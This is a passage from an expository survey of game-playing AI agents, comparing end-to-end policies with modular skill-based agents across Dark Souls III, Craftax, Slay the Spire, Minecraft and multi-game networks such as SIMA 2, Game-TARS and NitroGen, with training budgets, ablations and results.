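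250,000 steps is very little practice for an end-to-end policy. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained for weeks or months on large clusters. The Dark Souls result shows that five skills with their own rewards can learn part of a boss fight in 250,000 steps, which is too few for this particular single network. Testing what a single network can do with a large amount of training requires a game that runs much faster.

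### Craftax and 20 billion steps

The dungeon in Craftax is based on NetHack. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and descends to fight a final boss in a graveyard on level 8. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running game environments, the world has nine floors of 48 by 48 cells. The game has 67 achievements, such as planting a sapling or learning a spell, and the agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. An episode can last 100,000 steps.

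In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained one network with 14 million parameters, including an LSTM for memory, using PPO, the reinforcement-learning method also used to train the small models in CodeHack. The network had no recorded games to copy and no ready-made skills. It learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and defeated enemies down to level 6, two levels above the final boss. Its return was 162, which is 71% of the maximum. Return is a total of points, so this doesn't mean the network completed 71% of the achievements.

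Cornelisse considers Craftax hard because survival and progress conflict. A player who stops to collect iron for armour is exposed to monsters now but safer in the dungeon later. When the armour eventually protects the player, the learning method has to identify which of thousands of earlier actions contributed.

Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps to measure how far luck alone would get an agent. It made a wooden pickaxe fairly often, placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. An agent can reach those only after it has learned some of the easier ones, just as a player needs wood before making a wooden tool.

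A large training budget can produce enough rare successes for a policy to learn from them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an untrained player's episodes average 1,000 steps. The 250,000 steps of the Dark Souls baseline would contain 250 episodes, and the player would enter the dungeon in about one of them. A learning method can learn almost nothing from a single success. In 20 billion steps, the same player would enter the dungeon about 80,000 times, even if it never improved.

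The list of achievements also helps by rewarding many intermediate steps on the way to the boss, much as Najar's separate rewards guided the camera and movement skills. Cornelisse's policy learned its own behaviour, but people had chosen which intermediate steps to reward. The final return does not show how much these rewards, the network's memory and the number of training steps each contributed to the policy's success.

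### Why a fast simulator matters

Most reinforcement-learning systems run the game on ordinary processors and the network on a graphics card, so observations and actions must pass between the two. Matthews and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Craftax* by writing the game in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for graphics cards. The game and the network then run on the same chip, which can also run thousands of copies of the game at once. Craftax runs 169 times as fast as Crafter, the older game that inspired it. In a simpler version called Craftax-Classic, an ordinary PPO agent reached 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes.

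The programmer brycelelbach lists training speeds for Craftax on different hardware in *craftax.cu autocuda results*. The JAX version ran at 107,000 steps a second on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. At that speed, 20 billion steps take a little over two days. A version rewritten in the graphics card's programming language reached 3.0 million steps a second on a newer card, so the same training would take less than two hours. A network as large as Cornelisse's would probably run more slowly.

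Dark Souls III has no such shortcut, because each action takes at least a tenth of a second while the agent waits for the hero's animation to register. One copy of the game would need more than 63 years to run 20 billion steps, and finishing within a month would take almost 800 copies running at once. In about two and a half seconds, the JAX version of Craftax can run as many steps as the Dark Souls baseline gets in its entire training.

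How fast the game runs therefore affects which design makes sense. Writing five observation lists and five rewards is worth the trouble if it saves millions of steps that each take a tenth of a second, but worth much less if those steps take a few seconds in total.

### Slay the Spire, with and without search

Slay the Spire is a turn-based card game for one player. The player fights through a series of monsters, adds cards to a deck after each victory, and starts again from the beginning after losing. The programmer 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, describes a system that learned the original game from scratch on a desktop computer, in 13.8 million games over about a month. It won 90 of 100 test games with one character at the highest difficulty, including the optional final boss. Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained one network for each of six characters in the sequel, Slay the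 Spire 2, and won 62–77% of games at the highest difficulty. Human players of all levels who upload their games win 11–20% there. General-purpose language models are much weaker. On SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI that covers both games, they win more than 90% at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest, according to Simon Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*

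Some of these systems combine their network with search, which tries out possible continuations before each move:

| System | Training | Search while playing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar's five skills | About 230,000 steps | No | 44% of Phase 1 fights |
| Najar's single network | About 250,000 steps | No | 0% of Phase 1 fights |
| Cornelisse's network | 20 billion steps | No | 71% of maximum return |
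| AlphaDefect | 1.3–6.7 billion decisions per character | Optional | 62–77% without, 68–80% with |
| Amber Eye | 13.8 million games | Yes, up to 262,000 positions per move | 90% |

Amber Eye is not strictly an end-to-end policy, because a hand-written search program stands between its network and the game. AlphaDefect's results show that a network can also do well alone. For three of its characters, AlphaDefect uses search in the last two boss fights to compare up to four moves. The search plays each move forward for 12 decisions with randomly drawn cards and uses the network to rate the outcome. It replaces the network's first choice only if another move is clearly better. Search added between 2.7 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the character. Neither Amber Eye nor AlphaDefect can see which cards are coming.

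AlphaDefect has no separate skills, but its network has one set of outputs for playing cards in a fight and another for choices outside fights, such as which card to add to the deck. The training method credits each choice outside a fight with all the rewards up to the next such choice, just as an option is credited with the rewards of all its primitive actions. Chen and colleagues did not test this feature on its own.

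AlphaDefect's training used many steps but modest hardware. Each character took between 2.2 and 10.9 days to train, nearly always with one consumer graphics card for learning and a few hundred copies of the game running on ordinary processors.

### What a plateau can mean

Najar stopped training the single network because it had stopped improving. A learning curve can flatten because of the training settings, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that more practice would be useless. PPO uses a batch of recent play to estimate which actions to make more likely. If the batch is small and the change to the network is large, the change partly reflects chance results in that batch, and the network's progress can stall.

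Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied stalled learning in simulated worlds, including Kinetix, where the usual setup stopped improving after five billion steps. When they ran more copies of the world in parallel and adjusted the other settings to match, learning continued long past that point.

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea whenever AlphaDefect stalled by halving the size of the changes and doubling the batch size. The win rate of one character, the Silent, rose from 29% to 47% after one adjustment and from 53% to 63% after another. Some of these gains came from further practice. A researcher who stopped at the first plateau would still have underestimated the network's eventual win rate by more than half.

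A plateau after 250,000 steps, with one algorithm at mostly default settings, is therefore poor evidence about end-to-end policies in general. Najar's baseline still might not have recovered, because DQN learns differently from PPO.

Other failures persist however long the agent trains. Chen and colleagues removed the identities of cards, relics and enemies from the input of a partly trained network, then continued its training for about 140 million decisions. It won none of 1,000 games, while an unchanged copy won 57.3%. A player who can't tell one card from another can't build a good deck, so the missing information is a more likely cause than a lack of practice. Removing the game software's damage forecasts for each card lowered the win rate by only 8.3 points, because the network could partly work them out.

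A researcher can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If a single network starts to win with more training steps or better settings, the budget was the problem. If it still fails with the same information, rewards and available actions as the modular agent, and does not improve across several budgets, the single-network design is the more likely cause. Najar's experiment did not vary any of these for the baseline, so it cannot show which cause was responsible.

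Someone building an agent for Dark Souls III on one computer, however, can train it for only a limited number of steps. Even if a single network could master the fight in a billion steps, collecting them would take more than three years. The five skills won 44% of their Phase 1 fights after about 230,000 steps.

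## Minecraft: acting through programs or through keyboard and mouse

Najar's Dark Souls agent read the boss's position from the computer's memory, so it never had to find the boss on a screen. An agent can play all of Minecraft with similar help from a programming library, which reports where things are and can walk the agent to them, or it can look at the screen and use a keyboard and mouse. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four language-model agents had killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, through a programming library. A month earlier, a language model with a screen, keyboard and mouse had played for 141 hours without killing it.

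A Minecraft world consists of cubic blocks, which players dig up and craft into tools. They need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player first builds an obsidian portal and enters the Nether, a dimension full of lava. Monsters called blazes drop blaze rods there, and creatures called Endermen drop ender pearls. The player combines the two into Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End.

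### What each interface supplies

Mineflayer is an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A program that uses it can read the player's position, health and inventory, list nearby blocks and creatures, and perform basic actions such as digging, crafting or attacking. A pathfinding plugin plans a route to a point and moves the player along it. A program can collect a log with little more than three instructions: find the nearest log, go to it and dig. Walking to a point takes many primitive actions, so "go to" is already a hand-written skill.

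An agent with a screen, keyboard and mouse has to recognise the tree, turn towards it, walk up to it and hold down the mouse button. Minecraft updates 20 times a second, and breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds, so the agent has to keep the button down for about 60 decisions in a row. A network that pressed the button at random half the time would hold it that long about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

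The interfaces differ in what the agent perceives as well as in how it acts. Mineflayer gives the agent exact coordinates and the location of ore behind solid rock, while a human player looking at the screen has to judge distances by eye and can't see the hidden ore. But a program needs instructions for dangers before it runs. If a monster arrives while the agent is running a mining program without instructions for monsters, the agent keeps mining.

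### Voyager's skill library

In 2023, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) established the practice of having a language model write its own skill library. The model was GPT-4, and each skill was a JavaScript function that used Mineflayer. Voyager repeats this cycle:

1. *Curriculum.* GPT-4 reads the player's inventory, health, surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes a new task that is neither too hard nor already done.
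2. *Retrieval.* The system looks up the five stored skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the task and adds their code to the prompt.
3. *Code generation.* GPT-4 writes a function for the task, which can call the stored skills.
4. *Feedback.* The function runs in the game. GPT-4 then sees any error messages and reports, for example that the player needs seven more iron ingots, and revises the code.
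5. *Self-checking.* A separate call to GPT-4 judges from the player's state whether the task has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change.
6. *Storage.* If the task has succeeded, the function goes into the library. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

The system compares descriptions by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This makes a large library searchable, but it doesn't test preconditions. The closest match for "smelt iron" may require a furnace that the player doesn't have, and the system detects the problem only when the function fails. The F.E.A.R. planner checked such conditions before it chose an action.

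Over three runs of 160 rounds each, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best alternative its developers tested. It made iron tools in every run and a diamond tool in one. The developers also removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of the curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| No self-checking | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code instead of GPT-4 | Less than a fifth as many items |
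| No skill library | Progress levels off later in the run, and no run makes a diamond tool |

The curriculum and the self-checking therefore mattered more for finding items than Voyager's skill library did. The library's main benefit was speed on later tasks. The developers cleared the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four tasks it had not seen, three times each. Voyager completed all 12 attempts with its library and 11 without it. Making a diamond pickaxe took an average of 19 rounds with the library and 36 without it.

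### How much was in the supplied functions?

Voyager's developers gave GPT-4 functions such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `killMob` to use in writing skills, in addition to Mineflayer's basic commands. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that `mineBlock` scans for every matching block within 32 blocks, including those behind solid rock, then makes a single library call that does the walking, digging and picking up. A stored skill for mining five iron ores could be little more than one call to `mineBlock` with the number 5.

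OpenKAGE, a system in which groups of agents share what they learn, leaves out these functions so that the agents have to write their own. The difference is one of degree, because the agents can still use the library call that walks to a small batch of blocks, digs them and picks them up, as well as ready-made routines for fighting.

Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Voyager with the same interface as OpenKAGE and ran both on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They added Echo, which invents new tasks by analogy with successful ones, and a plain agent with no stored knowledge. Each method controlled 30 agents for 30 game days at hard difficulty:

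| Method | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents that entered the Nether | Deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16.2 |
| Echo | 26 | 0 | 0 | 73.6 |
| No stored knowledge | 16 | 0 | 0 | 27.9 |
| Voyager, rebuilt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 228.9 |

Voyager's poor result fits the idea that much of its competence lay in the supplied functions. But something else in the rebuilt Voyager must also have held it back, because the plain agent had the same interface and no skill library, and 16 of its 30 copies still made diamond tools. Voyager's agents often died in the same way dozens of times, and on average 88% of their deaths repeated an earlier one. Running Voyager with and without `mineBlock`, and changing nothing else, would show how much the function contributes.

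OpenKAGE's agents play in separate worlds and share only knowledge. At the end of each game day, an agent sorts what it has learned. It keeps private memories, such as the location of a chest, to itself. It shares its skills with the group, along with general advice and the conditions under which that advice applies. Every two days, a language model merges the advice, so that several reports of the same accident become one rule. Skills go into the shared library unchanged, because rewriting working code could break it.

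By day 30, each agent had access to about 132 skills and had written about 44 of them. Roughly two-thirds of all skill calls used another agent's skill. Even with the shared skills, no agent reached obsidian when Yuan and colleagues passed the advice on word for word instead of merging it. In the full system, one agent in five reached it, but those agents came from only four of the ten groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All the main runs also used a single world seed, so the results may not hold in other worlds.

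### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) left more of the skills to the model in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They placed four copies of Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind's language model, in a randomly generated world, with each copy controlling one player, and told them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode. The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

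The researchers supplied Mineflayer, its pathfinding plugin and a general-purpose coding agent that could edit files, search the web and keep notes. They provided no game strategy and no skills beyond the library. The agents' general instructions, the same as for any other task, were to check the result of every action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. None of the programs that ran in the game used the network.

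A few weeks earlier, two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon with more help. One gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 high-level Minecraft tools, in effect a hand-written skill library, and played on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planner with a model that selected actions, and played in Peaceful mode on a fixed world known to suit fast runs. The Gemini run shows that a team can win without a supplied library of game skills, though such a library might have saved many of the 27 hours.

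### What the agents wrote

The agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs before the win. A typical program ran for about half a minute and returned a text report, which the agent read before writing the next one. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the game kept running while the agents read and thought.

Some of the agents' code dealt with this delay. One background routine kept a player afloat in water between programs, much as safe defaults protect a F.E.A.R. soldier between orders. Another piece of code, used in 1,519 programs, stopped leftover instructions after a program had timed out. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command. All four agents later used a helper function with the fix, which appeared in 655 programs. The team thus built up a shared skill library, although, unlike Voyager, it had no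 system designed for storing and retrieving skills.

Finding the stronghold shows what an agent can do with exact coordinates. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. The player named janesick threw one from each of two places and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds. Each throw gives a line:

(x, z) = (x₀, z₀) + t(u, v)

Here (x₀, z₀) is a point on the eye's path, (u, v) is the eye's direction and t is the distance along the line. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5) with direction (0.324, −0.946). The program found that the two lines crossed at (432, −1376), about 1,280 blocks from that start. The portal room was 43 blocks from the crossing point. A human can use the same method, but has to aim and read the angles by hand.

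### Division of labour and 605 deaths

Ten minutes into the run, the agent janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, and another agent, auratian, replied with a different plan. They soon settled into roles, with gyldenia looking for food and supplies, bulicame mining diamonds, janesick making tools and auratian preparing the portal to the Nether. The portal was ready within two hours. No agent was permanently in charge, and each chose its own next program after reading the chat and the shared notes.

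To collect ender pearls, three players built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. Endermen are almost three blocks tall, so a player could provoke them from inside without letting them in. After five and a half hours, the team's shared store held 15 pearls. Bringing back blaze powder, which players make from blaze rods, took more than six hours. One player, janesick, burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it.

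The players died 605 times before the win, or once every 2.7 minutes across the team. A single death ends a game of NetHack, but a Minecraft player comes back to life, dropping everything it was carrying, and the items vanish after a few minutes. When auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, two players told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and how long remained before they vanished. Bulicame picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

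The fight in the End took nearly 14 of the 27 hours. Guides to the game explain that ten crystals on top of tall pillars restore the dragon's health, but the team spent more than seven hours in the End before auratian identified the crystals as the problem. Kenny saw the same gap between knowledge and play in NetHack. Once the agents had a plan, they climbed the pillars by stacking dirt beside them and destroyed all ten crystals in 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later.

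The four players had made about 24,000 model calls by the time they won. Faldor and colleagues estimate that these calls cost about $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at its standard price. The full session, which included a fifth agent that only observed and another day of play, cost about $810 or $1,620 at those two prices.

They also list the limits of the result. Through the library, the agents could see exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind rock, and could read the dragon's internal state. The game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. About 22% of its programs ended in an error, and the game server restarted six times. There was only one run, so the result can't show how often the setup would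 win.

### Learning from the screen: VPT and Dreamer

Most earlier work with keyboard and mouse trained a network specifically for Minecraft. The recordings on which such a network could train usually show only the screen, not the keys. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining*, or VPT (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), found a way round this:

1. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play together with their key presses and mouse movements.
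2. A network learned to infer each action from the images before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later images show the result.
3. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the missing actions.
4. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

The final network made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network trained with the same rewards but without imitation learning beforehand received almost no reward.

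DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, found diamonds without any human recordings. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on imagined play inside that model. People still chose the intermediate rewards, which encouraged actions likely to lead to a diamond. The researchers also reset the game every 30 minutes so that the agent would learn general rules rather than one particular world. Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, Hafner told Scientific American, whereas expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. The comparison puts Dreamer at a disadvantage because the experts had already learned the game, but Dreamer also played an easier version of Minecraft, which let it craft an item with a single command and break blocks faster than usual.

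Its successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), used the ordinary mouse and keyboard. It trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its learned world model. It then found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. Practising this way could also help with games such as Dark Souls III, which run too slowly for billions of training steps.

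All three systems are close to end-to-end policies, since none uses hand-written skills to choose key presses. Their targets were diamonds or diamond tools, which come much earlier in the game than the dragon.

### GPT-6 Astra at the keyboard

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, got much further. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had it play Minecraft through ordinary computer control for 141 hours, and it collected both blaze rods and ender pearls. At the time, Vals AI considered this the furthest any AI system had got in the game. In the same month, Astra won NetHack with a harness it had written itself.

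Astra then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, blew up the chest and the bed that marked where Astra would come back to life. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra discovered the loss only later, then only grew potatoes for hours. The article treats this as a humanlike loss of motivation, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that, because a player without equipment needs food, and a model that has lost track of a long plan may repeat a safe task.

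The Gemini team also lost important items several times, but its four players could pick up one another's belongings and keep supplies in different places. Astra's disaster is therefore as much evidence about playing alone as about playing from the screen.

### Skills made of key presses

An agent that plays from the screen can still write skills. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li et al., 2026) describes MFM, a harness that gives a model images of the game and some text, such as coordinates. The model can save notes and write procedures for later use. In one run, Astra cut a descending staircase step by step, turned the sequence into a procedure that takes the direction as a parameter, and called it 60 times. It also traced a death in lava to an older procedure that released the sneak key too early, and disabled that procedure.

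The researchers compared MFM with two other memory systems, PRO-LONG and VISTA, and with an agent that had no lasting memory. The model, prompts and game stayed the same. The test consists of 24 milestones that lead to the dragon, and these are Astra's averages over three worlds:

| Memory | Milestones reached |
|---|---|
| None that lasts | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG, a searchable text log | 11.0 |
| VISTA, stored images | 12.7 |
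| MFM, stored images, a searchable index, notes and procedures | 16.0 |

MFM's procedures account for only part of its advantage. Without them, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 9.0 milestones instead of 10.7. In a separate test on three new tasks, procedures from an earlier game reduced the number of steps by 30%, 26% and 7%. Remembering places can matter more. New agents searching for an ore in an unfamiliar world succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts without notes, and in 11 of 12 with notes from an agent that had already explored that world.

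No agent killed the dragon in these tests, but each had at most 36,000 steps. If a step is one update of the game, 36,000 steps is half an hour of play, which is less time than the Gemini team took to build its first portal.

### What a controlled comparison would need

It is tempting to conclude from the two long runs of 2026 that programs are better than a keyboard and mouse. But the runs differ in several other ways:

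| | Google DeepMind's run | Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
| Players | Four | One |
| What the model receives | Text from Mineflayer | The screen |
| How it acts | Programs, with pathfinding | Computer control |
| Length | 27 hours 14 minutes, up to the win | 141 hours |
| Furthest point | Killed the dragon | Blaze rods and ender pearls |

Any of the first four differences, or luck, could have decided the outcome. If both setups had a 50% chance of winning, one run of each would still produce exactly one win half the time. How each agent stored its notes may also matter, as it did in the tests by Su and colleagues.

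A fair test would keep the model, the number of players, the memory, the difficulty and the worlds the same, and change only the interface. It should also vary perception and action separately, because Mineflayer helps with both:

| | Acts through Mineflayer | Acts through keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Receives text from Mineflayer | A | B |
| Receives the screen | C | D |

Comparing A and C would show how much knowing exact positions and hidden blocks helps an agent that already has pathfinding. Comparing A and B would show how much pathfinding and ready-made commands help an agent that already knows where everything is. Another version of A could hide everything the player can't see. The model should be free to write procedures in all conditions, because otherwise the test would mix the effect of the interface with the effect of being able to build skills.

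The researchers would also have to decide whether to pause the game while the model computes its next action. OpenKAGE pauses the game between programs, whereas the Gemini agents played without pauses. Playing without pauses would favour a model that writes programs lasting half a minute over one that chooses single key presses, as it favoured AutoPILOT over VISTA.

Counting milestones would give useful results even if most runs failed to reach the dragon. Testing each of the four conditions in ten worlds would take 40 runs and cost about $21,000 at the introductory price of the Gemini run. The keyboard-and-mouse conditions would probably cost more because they need more decisions.

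## Policies trained on many games: what carries over to a new one

Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft before its four agents killed the dragon, and programmers had already written the Mineflayer library for that one game. In a game that nobody has prepared for, an agent can use only what carries over from other games. Researchers call this generalisation, but they use the word for at least four different tests:

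| Test | What stays the same | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New level | Rules, controls and goal | The layout | A freshly generated NetHack dungeon |
| New task | Rules and controls | The goal | A quest missing from the training data |
| New game with known controls | Keyboard and mouse, or gamepad | Appearance, menus, objects and many rules | A Viking survival game, for an agent trained on other survival games |
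| Game with unknown rules | At most the set of buttons | What the buttons do and what counts as winning | A puzzle without instructions |

Luo and colleagues point out that a new mode of a known game can change its rewards, opponents or rules, and that policies for Atari games have failed under such small changes. They also warn that an agent may succeed in a new game because it can already walk and pick things up, without having worked out any unfamiliar rules.

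It also matters whether the agent plays the new game immediately or trains on it first. An agent that needs 30 hours of recordings from a game may learn it faster than a network trained from scratch, but it could not play the game well before training on them.

### Three networks trained on many games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, ByteDance's Game-TARS and NVIDIA's NitroGen each use one network for many games:

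| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in training | Seven commercial games and three research environments | About 500 | More than 1,000 |
| Main source of play | Recordings of paid players | About 22,000 hours, much of it with players thinking aloud | 40,000 hours of online video |
| What it receives | An instruction, recent images and its own earlier text | An instruction, a description of the controls, recent images and its earlier thoughts | One image |
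| What it produces | Keys, mouse movements, reasoning and speech | Keys, mouse movements and occasional reasoning | The next 16 gamepad actions |

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, with further training on games. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), some of the gameplay recordings used in training come from pairs of people, one giving instructions while the other plays, so each instruction was given before the actions it explains. The recordings contain no reasoning, so the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning for a small set of good examples. SIMA 2 was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point, an instruction and a program to check the result. Training on games made SIMA 2 somewhat worse at other things. Its score on a mathematics test was 15.4% lower than the original model's, in relative terms.

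Game-TARS had to overcome a problem with imitation. In recorded play, more than 90% of actions simply repeat the previous one, so a network can look accurate by always repeating itself. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a remedy that gives repeated actions less weight in training:

w = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

Here k is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, including the current one. If a player holds down the mouse button for 60 steps to break a log, those steps get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to just under 2. Without the weighting, the steps would count for 60, and the moment when the player lets go would hardly matter.

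The developers also replaced keys at random. In some training examples, X moved the hero forward instead of W, and the text given to the network explained the change. The network therefore had to use the description of the controls instead of a memorized key layout. The developers also scaled mouse movements at random, because the same movement can turn the camera a little in one game and a lot in another.

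Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained NitroGen on videos in which players display their gamepad in a corner of the screen. They trained a separate network to read the pressed buttons from this display, and it identified the state of the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They then hid the display so that NitroGen couldn't copy the button presses from it. When they trained on all 71,000 hours of collected video, NitroGen too often pressed no buttons, so they kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time. Game-TARS kept the pauses because waiting is sometimes the right move.

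### How far each one is end-to-end

NitroGen comes closest to a pure end-to-end policy. A single network turns an image into gamepad actions, with no language, planner or record of earlier events. Without language input, it can't take instructions. Magne and colleagues chose test tasks in which the opening image makes the goal clear, and they paused the game while the network computed its actions.

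SIMA 2 and Game-TARS also turn images into key presses without hand-written skills, but both can write out reasoning before they act. Fixed code converts SIMA 2's text into key presses. In Game-TARS, a fixed procedure discards old images but keeps the reasoning written with them, so the network can use information from more than 2,000 past steps.

SIMA 2 still needs instructions in a new game. It got through the first 15–20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, while a person told it what to do next. In options terminology, the person was the controller and SIMA 2 supplied the skills. DeepMind also tried Gemini Pro as the controller. Gemini Pro watched recent video at intervals, gave instructions in words and kept a written summary for its next turn. The combined system built a campfire by following a diagram, but it is a modular agent with two layers, like PUBG Ally.

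### Results on games missing from training

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game released in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained little about it. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from a collection called MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, it managed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. Each kind of task had 15 starting configurations, so 26 out of 50 is not a 52% success rate.

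People who had never played these games succeeded in about 19% of attempts on a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a selection from ASKA. DeepMind counted only their first attempts, because players learned a game's basics within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore covers only the first few minutes of play. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to fail because it searched in the wrong places.

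SIMA 2 can improve in a new game through further training. In ASKA, Gemini proposed tasks and rated videos of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on this rated play. The method requires no human recordings of the new game, but SIMA 2's performance after this training no longer measures what carried over from earlier games.

Game-TARS roughly doubled the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks, but Minecraft was in its training data, so this tested it on new tasks in a familiar game. Browser games, the shooter ViZDoom and a simple simulator called MiniWorld were new to it. It played the 3D browser games nearly as well as first-time human players and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet at ViZDoom. Those three were the leading general models of 2025, and newer ones play much better.

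*Lumine* (2025), another agent, lasted longer in games it had not been trained on. It completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

To test NitroGen on a new game, Magne and colleagues left that game out of the initial training, then trained NitroGen on a limited number of recordings from it. They compared the result with an identical network trained only on those recordings. NitroGen's success rate was 10% higher in a dungeon game viewed from above and 25% higher in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so an improvement of 25% would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%.

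With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the advantage was 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only 5% in tasks built on that game's own mechanics. Swinging a sword and walking round obstacles are similar in many games, while a special mechanic may exist in only one.

### Interface skill carries over, knowledge of a world mostly doesn't

A 2026 study by Kuan Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern systematically. As Luo and colleagues report, the team continued training pretrained models on games in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of worlds and the size of the model. More data improved play in the models' training worlds, while more variety improved play in related worlds but did little for distant ones.

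Training also had two phases. Early on, the models learned to use the interface, such as how mouse movements relate to the view on the screen, which helped in nearly all worlds. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones. So a model that trains longer on the same games can keep improving at them without getting better at a very different game.

Gamer, an eight-billion-parameter model that performs nearly as well when a game doesn't pause, builds on this result. It was trained first on about 2,400 hours of play from public collections and Honkai: Star Rail, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from Honkai: Star Rail alone, and finally by reinforcement learning. Its training excluded two side quests. After the first stage, Gamer completed 34.4% of the steps in one and 47.9% in the other. After the last stage, it completed 80.0% and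 83.6%.

These large gains were on new tasks in a game that Gamer had practised for hundreds of hours. They show how much an agent can improve by learning one world well, but not whether the improvement would help in another game.

Transfer to a new game seems to work best when its controls match those of the old ones. Luo and colleagues describe a small network that learned from hand-written programs playing two or three browser games. It then completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts at one new game and 24 of 30 at another, compared with 19 and 12 for the best other methods. Its advantage was less reliable further into the games. In Doodle Jump, its best progress was 39.4%, compared with 24.3% for the strongest alternative, but in GeoDash it was slightly behind, with 58.0% compared with 59.6%.

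Training on a wider range of games also helps. In Game2Player, one language model built browser games while others played them, producing 568 games and 307 hours of play. Training on this play raised a nine-billion-parameter model's progress from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, the collection of browser games used to test AutoPILOT.

Some of the players in that project were programs written by language models, and *Game2Player* (2026) compares what a network learns from each kind of player. On GameWorld, training on recordings of the programs alone produced the best results. On the project's own test, the network learned more from fewer examples when it was trained on recordings of models playing from screenshots. Hand-written or model-written skills can therefore help train an end-to-end policy even if it never calls them, because it can learn from recordings of them playing.

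### Two kinds of agent in 34 adventure games

Few studies have tested end-to-end and modular agents on the same unfamiliar games. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tested both on 34 short browser adventures, including detective stories and escape rooms. The agents saw only the screen and had 1,000 actions to finish each story. The games have no strict time limits, so slow agents were not at a disadvantage.

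The researchers classed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer control, OpenAI's computer-using agent and the smaller UI-TARS as end-to-end because, in each, one system handles perception, planning and action. They classed Cradle and Agent S2 as modular. Cradle has separate modules for tasks such as reading the screen, choosing the next goal, writing skills and storing memories.

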